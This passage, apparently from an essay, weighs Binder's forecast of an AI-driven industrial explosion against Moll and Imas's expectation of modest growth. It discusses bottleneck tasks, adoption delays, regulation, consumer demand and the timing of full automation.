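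The argument depends on people being able to switch tasks. Twenty times as many workers could pack boxes within weeks, but if the missing task were aligning the optics in a lithography machine, industry would have to wait for people to learn it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for continued growth, from supplementary work, which is not. If AI can do all valuable work, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, while people may keep some supplementary jobs. A single steelworks task that is hard to automate could therefore slow industry, whereas continued demand for human singers would not.

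Binder treats slow adoption as a delay rather than an obstacle. Nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few years of adoption add little to the uncertainty. He also expects AI to spread quickly, because hiring an AI worker would be more like hiring a skilled employee than installing a new kind of machine. Moll and Imas reject this comparison, arguing that introducing AI is different from adding a million new workers to the economy. Even if Binder is right, a delay of a few years matters a good deal to a forecast covering only the next ten or fifteen years.

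The effect of regulation is harder to judge. Binder expects it to slow deployment but not prevent it, because an automated industry could be built almost anywhere and would be very profitable. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to another, and if the United States held back while China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. This reasoning is fairly convincing for neighbouring states that can buy the same machines. It is less convincing for a small country acting alone, which would start with little industry and have to import equipment. Only one company makes the machines for the most advanced chips, so a few governments could slow everybody else down a lot. The argument from competition also supports the claim that somebody would build such an industry, not a forecast of US growth before 2034.

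Readers have also asked who would buy all the output. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would want a new car every other day. Another replied that automated factories can keep expanding without consumers, as they do in factory-building games, and that an arms race could absorb any amount of output. The first commenter thought these were special cases, not a normal continuation of the present economy.

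Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so people would want the extra goods from at least the first three doublings. But if wages fell and the profits went to a small number of owners, firms might have too few customers to justify new factories, unless governments redistributed the income or bought the output themselves. We can't tell from the input-output tables or the maximum growth rate whether enough customers could pay.

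### Where the two sides disagree

Very little of this dispute is about how fast factories can be built. Moll and Imas's five assumptions don't include construction times, although scarce inputs and reluctant investors could make construction take longer. Increasing every lag in the transition model from six months to a year delays the first doubling of electricity by about a year and a half. That would shift a forecast, but it would not reduce annual doublings to 4–5% growth.

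Binder goes further and says the usual prediction of slow growth is implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. That is mostly right for physical output. But how quickly firms adopt AI, whether they expect customers, and how much people save are economic questions that affect when growth would speed up. What people choose to buy also determines how much of the growth would appear in GDP.

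The date of full automation makes the largest difference. If it came in 2030 and the transition took four to five years, electricity output would double by about 2035 and again a couple of years later. Moll and Imas expect single-digit growth for the next 15 years, so their expectation, Binder's estimate of the maximum growth rate, or both would be badly wrong. If full automation came in 2042, both could be correct.
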